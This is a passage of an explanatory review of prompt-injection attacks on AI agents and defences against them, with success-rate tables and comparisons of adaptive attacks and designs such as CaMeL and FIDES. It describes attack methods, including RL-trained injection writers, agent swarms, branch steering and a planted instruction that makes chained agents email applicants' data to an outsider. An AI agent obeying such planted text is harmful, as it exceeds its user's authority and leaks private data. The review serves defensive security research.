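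The 12 defences work in four ways. Some add wording or markers that keep the model's attention on the user's request. Others train the model on examples of attacks. Detectors scan text for signs of an injection, and the rest run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence. Against agents, they mainly used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed injections, another model scored the results, and the best attempts went back to Gemini for improvement. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. For other defences, they trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. They also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

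Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injections, let through 2% of static attacks on AgentDojo, but the search broke it in 96% of scenarios. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ, another training defence, and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, failed in 95% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker had its full description, and still failed in 76% when the attacker knew nothing about it.

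The group published enough detail to compare costs for the defences that can be added to any agent. In the table below, success is the share of scenarios broken. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard one, and the median covers only scenarios that the search eventually broke.

| Defence added | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
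|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (markers) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeated request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
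| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

PIGuard protected Gemini best. It raised the median number of queries an attack needed from 13 to 46, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half, from 74% to 39%. That trade heavily favours the attacker, even though the median somewhat understates PIGuard's effect because the search ended without a successful attack in 29% of the scenarios.

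Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not what it costs to break. They argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no security in the cryptographer's sense. Most of these defences would also fail on economic grounds, because the search for a working attack usually needed a few dozen queries. An economist might still accept a defence that took a day on a cluster to break, because that could cost more than most people's inboxes are worth to a thief.

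Human contestants did better than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search broke 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%. When MELON protected GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, only 1.1% of submissions worked, but a real attacker would have needed only one of them. The prize money came to $500 for each of the 40 challenges, which doesn't account for the time of contestants who won nothing.

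### How far those failures reach

These results don't settle how well today's commercial agents are protected. Many of the broken defences were academic projects. Three of the four detectors were small classifiers built on a language model from 2018, and the trained models had learned from fixed collections of attacks. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that this kind of training had already failed in image recognition, where meaningful protection came from creating new attacks during training. OpenAI's self-play does that, so the results do little to weaken the case for GPT-Red.

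GPT-5 Mini was also more resistant than the headline figure implies. With Spotlighting added, the search broke it in 47% of scenarios. The researchers believe the search would have succeeded in many more with a bigger budget, but they didn't test this. The search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so continuing it would probably have added little. Restarting it might have helped more, because results varied a lot between runs.

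A bigger gap in the test is that the group skipped designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tried an adaptive attack on a related defence, Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls from outside the model. Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. As the paper notes, this was one hand-written attack on one weak model, so it can't show that rules outside the model are safe. But it does suggest that the pattern of near-total failure is specific to defences that rely on a model's judgement of the text.

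### Training an attacker without a laboratory's budget

The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* used one of the best models of its day, but a much smaller model can learn to write effective injections. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called RL-Hammer from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, on a single server node. It had no access to the internals of its commercial targets, and its reward depended only on whether each injection worked and had the right format. Before training, the model succeeded in none of 100 test cases against GPT-4o or GPT-5. Versions trained against those targets succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. *Learning to Inject* (2026) used a similar method to train an attacker with only 1.5 billion parameters.

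The attacking model learns little when every attempt fails, so Wen and colleagues had to include easier targets in the training. Their settings (310 goals, eight attempts at each, 40 passes) imply roughly 100,000 attempts on each target, which a company that monitors its service might notice. Once training ends, further attacks cost very little. RL-Hammer often produced wording that suited many goals, and an attacker could reuse it without the model that found it.

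An attacker trained on one model may not succeed against others. The one trained on GPT-4o also succeeded in 56% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in 1% against GPT-5 and in none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone who wants to attack the customers of several companies may therefore have to pay for training several times.

### Google DeepMind's cooperating attackers

By autumn 2026, the static injections used in the usual tests had mostly stopped working against the best models, and recorded attacks from Gray Swan's public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) concluded that these low success rates were due to weak tests rather than secure models.

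The 100 new scenarios use 249 simulated tools from 53 areas of everyday life. In each scenario, an agent works on a user's task in one area, and the attacker tries to make it use a particular tool from another. For example, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record someone's blood pressure and heart rate. The injection is in the last tool result the agent reads. An attack counts as a success only if the agent next calls the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the right details.

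The goal of recording a heart rate is deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to email someone's passwords because it recognises theft, yet still follow a stranger's instruction that looks innocent. Harmless goals test whether the model follows instructions only from those authorised to give them. Kurakin and colleagues add that an attacker could combine innocent steps into something harmful. But attackers usually want something plainly harmful, such as stolen passwords, and a model that recognises theft may refuse even when it would otherwise obey a stranger. These scenarios therefore probably make models look easier to exploit than they are.

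The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent could test 20 injections, so the group could make up to 320 queries per scenario. The agents shared notes, saw one another's best attempts and started from a library of approaches that had worked against an older Gemini model. After each test they learned how close they had come. In the main experiments they couldn't read the defender's reasoning, which would have helped them. Google's defences outside the model were turned off.

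The next table shows the share of scenarios in which each defender resisted the attack. The weakest attacker used Gemini 3.6 Flash for all its agents, and the strongest used Gemini 4 Argon.

| Defender | 150 queries, weakest attacker | 150 queries, strongest attacker | 320 queries, strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
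| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 42.1% | 23.1% | 12.3% |

Average resistance at 150 queries fell from 42.1% to 23.1% as the attacker improved. About two-thirds of that drop came from two defenders, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Resistance could not fall much further in the three least resistant models, all open-weight, because even the weakest attacker broke them more than 90% of the time. The attackers improved unevenly. Those built on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash did equally well on average, the one built on 3.8 Flash did slightly better, and the one built on Argon did far better than the rest.

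Argon's agents checked the shared results more often than weaker models did, so they focused on promising approaches sooner. They were also better at wording injections to avoid suspicion. Kurakin and colleagues think this ability goes with general hacking skill, because Argon also scored far higher than the other attackers on a test of exploiting software flaws. The link is still a guess, because they compared only five models and the other four don't clearly fit the pattern.

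When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, the defender resisted in 34% of scenarios if the attacking agents had a fixed, ready-made library, and in 35% if the library started empty and stayed that way. When the agents could add each success to the library and use it in later scenarios, resistance fell to 5%. This surprisingly large drop is the best evidence for the reuse argument, though it concerns the reuse of lessons more than of texts. An attacker who has broken one agent knows something about how to break the next, even if the original wording no longer works. But the 100 scenarios share a common design, and lessons would carry over less easily between real products.

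### The newest model was the hardest to break

Optimists can also cite the same figures. Argon resisted the strongest attacker in 66% of scenarios after 320 queries, while no other model exceeded 10%. None of the three weaker Gemini attackers broke it in the main comparison at 150 queries. In separate runs, attackers built on the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 succeeded against it about 3% of the time.

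When each Gemini model was tested against an attacker built from the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 17% of scenarios at 150 queries, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and Argon in 87%. The comparison isn't clean, because the Flash models belong to Google's smaller and cheaper line and Argon doesn't. Still, resistance rose overall, and it should have fallen if attackers gained more than defenders from each advance in AI.

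An agent is in more danger when the attacker's model is stronger than its own. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios against an equally capable attacker but in only 34% against Argon. An agent kept on an older model can therefore become easier to attack as attackers' models improve, even though the agent itself has not changed. Outsiders would have more trouble than Google's researchers in using Argon for attacks, because the researchers ran it without the safety classifiers that screen its use.

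The 66% figure could also fall under a longer or stronger attack. The first 150 queries broke Argon in 13 scenarios and the next 170 broke it in another 21, so attacks were succeeding faster when the budget ran out, presumably because the agents had learned from their early failures. The attackers also used a fixed library against Argon. They might have done considerably better if they could have built on each success, as they did against 3.8 Flash.

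The report counts queries but doesn't say what they cost. Argon probably costs more to run than a Flash model, so attackers with the same number of queries didn't have equal budgets, and some of what looks like greater skill may come from higher spending. The results come closer than most to the comparison needed to calculate a cost slope, but nobody can calculate one without those prices.

These figures are for bare models, with Google's outer defences turned off. Kurakin and colleagues ran one small test with the defences on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios, Gemini 3.6 Flash as the defender and GLM-5.3 as the attacker. With 25 queries, their attack broke six scenarios, while an existing public attack tool broke two. The same model was almost completely defeated without the outer defences, but the difference could come from the defences, the smaller query budget, the weaker attacker or the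 harmful goals. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

### Whether defenders can revise fast enough

The title *The Attacker Moves Second* leaves out the developer's chance to respond to the attack. OpenAI emphasised this response in a December 2025 post, in which it also doubted that prompt injection would ever be fully solved. It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which also keep changing and which nobody expects to eliminate. But it was optimistic that a fast enough response could keep reducing the harm.

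OpenAI's optimism rests on the advantages that GPT-Red would later draw on: private access to its own models, including reasoning that it doesn't show to users, and far more computing power than most attackers have. The company retrains the agent against each new class of injection and also looks for other fixes, such as changes to monitoring or to the safety instructions the model receives. It also watches for real attacks across its services and feeds what it learns into the same process. The post accompanied one such update, a retrained browser agent already released to all ChatGPT Atlas users. Google describes a similar routine for Workspace, its office software, in which internal teams and outside programmes look for new attacks so that the company can respond before criminals use them.

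A quick response shortens the time in which an attacker can reuse an attack, though it doesn't make attacks harder for attackers to find. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a working text costs $200 to find. If it reaches 1,000 agents before the developer blocks it, the attacker has paid 20 cents per agent, but if it reaches only ten, the attacker has paid $20 per agent. The reuse argument is weakest here, because spreading a text more widely also makes it more likely to be noticed.

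That helps less against an attacker targeting a few valuable victims. A text sent to five company directors may never show up in a provider's monitoring, and the attacker can afford to spend thousands of dollars on it. Retraining also has to block more than the exact wording, given how much Argon's agents gained from remembering what had worked before. OpenAI's post doesn't give the time between discovering an attack and releasing an updated agent. That time largely determines how many people an attacker can reach with one text.

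## The view that the system around the model should carry the defence

Security engineers who hold a third view think defenders shouldn't rely on training the model to resist attacks. They assume that some text will eventually fool any model, so they build the surrounding system to limit the damage a fooled model can do. If no wording can make an agent send a file to a stranger, an attacker gains nothing by spending more on the search for better wording.

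This approach reduces what the agent can do. How much depends on the design, the task and the model, and the published figures vary a lot.

### The argument from social engineering

OpenAI has invested heavily in training, but it has also argued for limiting what agents can do. Its post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. The attacker presents the theft as routine office work instead of telling the agent to drop its instructions. One email of this kind, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked in 50% of tests.

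A filter that inspects such an email has to determine whether the story is true, often without the necessary context, because the email contains no obviously hostile command. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie and says that filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks.

A customer-service worker who can issue refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so companies give the worker rules and also use software to cap the refunds. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to agents. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability to misuse, such as sending data to a third party. ChatGPT's Safe Url feature restricts that capability. When it detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way.

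OpenAI also still relies on training. It says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is for the rest. The post gives no success rate for either layer. Safe Url also has to recognise the dangerous transmission, so it has no proof of security.

### How CaMeL handles one request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that aims for something closer to a proof. CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass the quarantined model's output along by name without reading it.

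Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

1. The privileged model sees the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
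2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. For the two extractions it gives the notes to the quarantined model, which has to return its answer in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches labels, which the paper calls capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it carries the notes' label.
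4. Before the email leaves, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the email goes out. If not, the system can ask the user.

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the notes to replace Bob's address with their own. In Willison's original design, the quarantined model could return the false address and the document would go to the attacker, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. In CaMeL, the attacker can still fool the quarantined model, but the address is labelled as coming from an untrusted file, and the check catches it. The attacker also can't add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything read the notes.

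The planted text could still make the quarantined model name the wrong document, and if Bob is allowed to read that document too, the email goes out. The labels record where data came from and where it may go, but not whether it is the data the user had in mind.

### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar labels but plans differently. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one listing who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions on all of its sources. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The summary is labelled untrusted if either file is.

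Policies then use these labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The agent can send data only to people who are allowed to read it. For some tools, meeting either condition is enough.

The planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL's writes the whole program in advance. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass to tools without reading them. The planner can read a variable if it needs to, but its whole context then becomes untrusted and it can no longer take consequential actions.

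FIDES avoids this problem for simple decisions. If the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one, the planner's decision depends only on whether a request exists. The quarantined model outputs yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. An attacker can influence the answer but can't fit an instruction into a single bit. The quarantined model then extracts the date and participants, which go into the calendar without entering the planner's context.

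### Which guarantee holds, and when

People sometimes describe these designs as provably secure, but each proof covers only certain harms and depends on certain assumptions.

| Protection | What it rules out | What has to be true | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance (CaMeL) | Steps that the plan doesn't contain | The planner sees only trusted text, and every tool call goes through the interpreter | Supply false values, or steer the agent to a different branch of the plan |
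| Label checks (CaMeL, FIDES) | Actions and data transfers that the policy forbids | Labels and policies are correct | Learn something from the order or timing of the agent's actions |
| Withdrawal of dangerous tools before untrusted text arrives | Leaks beyond those the task itself involves | The tools never come back while the text is in context, and each injection triggers a single call | Corrupt answers that don't need those tools |

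The last row comes from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026). Dongol, who checked the proofs by computer, compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure in this sense if an injection lets outsiders learn nothing about its secrets that they couldn't also learn from the twin. Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar leaks nothing extra, because a genuine request would have obtained it too, but an injection that obtains her password-reset code is a new leak.

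The proof for withdrawing tools also assumes that the moment when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers. Timing matters too, because an agent that reads a hostile email before giving up its sending tool may obey the injection and use the tool in between.

Dongol's results on approvals are more useful day to day. If Alice approves "an email", an injected call can use up her approval to send private data, and her own reply never goes out. If she approves the exact message, the injection can send only that message. An attacker who can time the reply might still learn whether some private value matches its text, but that is a much smaller leak.

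These proofs don't cover agents whose model chooses every step as it goes, because such agents have no fixed plan to compare with. They also don't cover attacks that do damage without leaking anything. A monitor that blocks every action would pass, so Dongol says developers have to test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

A guarantee for one agent may also fail when several work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data policies. One agent summarised a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, obeyed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers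 fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, the fix reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% of scenarios to zero.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, using GPT-4o. In a static attack, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policy, and none succeeded when policies were on. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack.

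| Setting | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policies | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack (team chat) | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The loss was about 46 percentage points in banking and team chat, where many tasks require the agent to read something before it can choose its next step. Travel doesn't fit this pattern, but a weak planner explains much of the loss there. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an early reasoning model.

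Estimates of CaMeL's task completion rate vary more. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) cite its published result with GPT-4o, 53.6% of AgentDojo tasks, and report measuring 83.0% for an undefended agent. Two later papers, *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026), report their own tests of CaMeL, in which it completed only about 30% of tasks. In *SecureClaw*, it completed 29 of 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks.

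Part of this spread may come from how testers prepared the tools. CaMeL's planner writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added such descriptions for every tool, as the original CaMeL team had done. In their test on professional tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL seems to reduce completion less when the planner is better. Better planners may also need CaMeL less often, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the security test without it. The researchers warn that this result does not show general robustness, because stronger adaptive attacks have broken every leading model tested.

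CaMeL also takes more computation, with a typical task using 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens, according to its published figures. The slowdown can be greater than this because the system may have to rewrite its program several times. In a test for *ToolFence* (2026), the average task took 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without it. Few people would wait that long for an assistant to send one email, though the delay might not matter for work that runs overnight.

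Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Willison, with two decades in application security, doubts that ordinary users can do it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect companies with hundreds of internal tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. The published figures cover tasks, tokens and seconds, but not hours of policy writing, which could easily be the largest cost for such a company.

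### Why the attacker's budget drops out

The defender's work grows with the variety of what an agent does, because every new tool needs a policy, every source of data needs a label, and every kind of task needs a plan that can handle what the agent may find. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that a CaMeL plan for an AgentDojo task had on average 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. When they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, the average plan had 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches. These plans had to allow for a pop-up or an unexpected window at any point, and about half of each plan never ran.

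The guarantee doesn't depend on how much the attacker spends. An attacker with a thousand times more compute might make the quarantined model return any address, but the interpreter would apply the same check to it. The cost slope doesn't apply to attacks that the guarantee covers, because no budget is enough for them to succeed. The developer can add users without writing new policies, but adding a tool takes more work even if nobody ever attacks it.

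The attacker's budget matters again where the guarantee no longer applies. Foerster and colleagues showed this with an attack they call branch steering. Their agent's plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can lead the agent to the attacker's site without adding anything to the plan. In another version, they used gradient-based search to alter an advertisement's pixels until the vision model returned the position the attacker wanted. That attack got past their strongest check, in which a second model reviewed the first one's answer. As before, the attacker is trying to fool a model, but can now choose only among actions already in the plan.

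### Cheaper layers and what they miss

Most developers can't rebuild their agents around a fixed plan, and many add simpler protections instead. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested several of these on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack success rate below is the share of scenarios in which a static attack worked.

| Layer | Extra work | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success rate | What it misses |
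|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 83.0% | 57.7% | |
| Detector | A small classifier reads each tool result | 41.5% | 8.0% | Plausible stories and new wording |
| Tool filter | A model picks the necessary tools once, at the start | 73.1% | 6.8% | Attacks that use a tool the task needs |
| Sanitizer | A second model rewrites each tool result | 74.1% | 0% | Anything the second model fails to recognise |

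Small detectors add hardly any delay. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that agents with classifier filters ran about as fast as undefended ones, and sometimes faster. But the detector in the table halved the number of tasks the agent completed, a larger drop than CaMeL caused. Newer detectors raise fewer false alarms, though adaptive attacks have broken most of the ones that researchers have tested.

The sanitizer and CaMeL both stopped every attack in this comparison, and the sanitizer kept more of the agent's usefulness. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude from their own result that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. CaMeL's design rules out these attacks, whereas the sanitizer has to recognise each new attack. On another benchmark, 16.3% of attacks got past the sanitizer, although the researchers attribute this partly to harmless actions that the benchmark counted as attacks.

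Narrow permissions are probably the most efficient defence, because they take almost no computation and hold even if the model is completely fooled. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, passes on a rule for risky uses. Developers should deny an agent at least one of the three things that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. For example, an email agent could read messages only from known senders, or write only to approved addresses.

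The rule is harder to follow for a general assistant, because its usefulness comes from combining these abilities. A tool filter can't help with the request about Bob's document either, since sending email is part of the job. In tests by Costa and colleagues, a tool filter reduced successful injections from 152 to 20.

Asking the user to confirm an action takes little compute and some of the user's time. It can stop an attack that every automatic check has missed, provided the user reads and understands the request.

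### When the agent has to act on what it reads

A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants it to follow the instructions in the file. FIDES blocks the payment because reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, and payments require a trusted context. Costa and colleagues say that most of the failed tasks they inspected failed as intended, but a user whose bill goes unpaid may still consider that a failure.

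The objection is much stronger for some jobs than for others. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that an assistant for email and similar work should rarely let untrusted text decide which actions it takes, or in what order. The AgentDojo figures support this for office work, where only 5% of tasks depend on such text, but not for banking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept that their designs gain security by stopping agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and Willison (2025) notes this with approval in a post about the paper, of the same title.

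One reply is that many tasks need less freedom than they seem to. Foerster and colleagues report that their planner, which never sees the screen, kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically checked tasks on its own. The isolated version completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. Someone would also have to pick out the successful attempt. Still, hardly anyone expected an agent whose planner can't see the screen to operate a computer at all.

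Another reply is to let the user vouch for the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider an email containing a list of ten jobs. An agent built on FIDES would need ten approvals to do them. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, can instead ask the user once whether to trust the email, and then do all ten. This saves a lot of time if the email is legitimate. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job and the user overlooks it, the agent will trust that one too.

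### Harm through text alone

An attacker may not need the agent to take any forbidden action. If the user asks for a summary of an email, an instruction planted in it can make the quarantined model omit or misstate something, and the user may act on the faulty summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a tampered draft could carry private data, or further injections aimed at the user's coworkers.

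FIDES could forbid untrusted text in outgoing messages, as Costa and colleagues suggest, but then the agent could no longer email a summary of anything a stranger wrote. Tallam and Miller instead propose scanning the output, which again relies on a detector and has the same weaknesses. Defence against this kind of harm still depends on how well the quarantined model resists manipulation, so developers who adopt CaMeL have reason to keep paying for training.

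### Users who approve everything

Most of these designs ask the user to decide when a policy doesn't settle the matter, and users tend to approve. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people pay less attention as requests accumulate. The Frontier Model Forum warns that confirmations may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them.

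Kolluri and colleagues use this objection to argue for the stricter designs. Studies usually give a protected agent no human help, then compare it with an ordinary agent as if a person had approved all its risky actions, without counting those approvals. Real products ask for them, and an agent with labels can skip the ones that its policy shows to be safe. When the researchers counted approvals, even simple label tracking reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo with no loss in completed tasks. PRUDENTIA, which takes the policies into account when planning, reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

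Flowsh, a Microsoft system, does the same for agents that type commands into a computer. A command's effects are hard to predict, so Flowsh runs it in isolation and records which files and websites it reads. It holds back changes to files until they pass the policy or the user approves them, and it blocks forbidden network requests before they leave. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asks whenever it can't be sure an action is safe, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on a coding benchmark, but it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. When Flowsh ran without any approvals, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded. The researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output after the injection. A real attacker would have to work for that control, so the result doesn't depend on how hard the model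 is to fool.

### Lowering the overhead

Several systems from 2026 save computation by using a language model only where ordinary software can't decide. ToolFence compares each tool call with a blueprint of the task and uses a model only when they don't match. In one test, it took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took nearly 13 times as long. AgentSys checks commands that change something but skips those that only read data.

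*CapLite* (2026), a defence for small models, used 17,100 tokens per task, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 with no defence. No attack on it succeeded, while 20 of 13,935 got past CaMeL, and the two completed about as many tasks. Despite using fewer tokens, CapLite still traded some usefulness for security. Three less strict defences had task completion rates under attack that were 5.9 to 11.6 percentage points higher than CapLite's, but each let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

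Agents that operate a screen are still expensive to protect. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, but their version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planner at every step. The protected agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) used 7.5 times as many planner tokens as an ordinary one. About 73% of those tokens were repeats of the same fixed text, which providers can store and reread for a tenth of the normal price. Such engineering should keep making protection cheaper, but people will still have to write just as many policies.

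## Does training on known attacks protect against new ones?

Developers can train a model only on attacks that somebody has already found, so the training has lasting value only if it also helps the model resist new ones. Otherwise, developers will soon have to pay for more training. Shi and colleagues thought training on hand-written attacks would probably teach a model to resist only those attacks, because it may fail against new ones even in the same scenario.

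The clearest public record comes from four papers whose first author is Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley. Each paper after the first presents a method meant to fix a weakness in the previous one.

### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a telephone fraud. Early payphones sent voices and control signals over the same channel, so a caller could whistle a 2600 Hz tone and get free calls. Phone companies stopped this by separating the two. StruQ similarly gives a language model one channel for the developer's prompt and another for data. Ordinary software puts reserved markers between them and removes any imitation of those markers from the data.

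The model still reads everything as one sequence, so it has to learn what the markers mean. Chen and colleagues took ordinary training examples, added a second instruction to the data part of some of them, and trained the model to follow only the instruction in the prompt. Every hand-written attack they tried then succeeded less than 2% of the time. They also tested two automated attacks that were not used in training. On a Llama model, the success rate fell from 97% to 9% for TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the injection, but only from 97% to 58% for GCG, a gradient-based search.

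*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) suggests a reason for the second result. StruQ's training made the right answer more likely but never showed the model a wrong one. This hardly matters for an image classifier with a few labels, because making one label more likely makes the others less likely. But a language model has countless possible answers, so it can become more likely to answer the user without becoming much less likely to obey the attacker.

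SecAlign therefore uses preference training. Each example has an input containing an injection, a good answer that responds to the user and a bad answer that responds to the injection. Training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. No hand labelling is needed, because it's always clear which answer is good.

The SecAlign models were trained on only two simple kinds of injection. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against them, and optimised attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases, under a quarter of their rate against StruQ. The researchers concluded that the defence generalised well to attacks that had not yet been invented.

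### Meta-SecAlign and the attacks that broke it

Later work undermined that conclusion, and the first problem was a loss of utility. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that when SecAlign was applied to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always put the simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, whether or not it was an attack. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model sometimes returned nothing.

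Meta-SecAlign gives untrusted text its own message role, called "input". It takes both the good and the bad training answers from the undefended model, so that training doesn't pull the model towards another model's style. It also puts about half of the simulated injections at the start of the data, and this change raised the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 15.5% to 84.5%. That is higher than the undefended model's share, apparently because the training also fixed some faults specific to this version of Llama, such as repeating tool calls in a loop.

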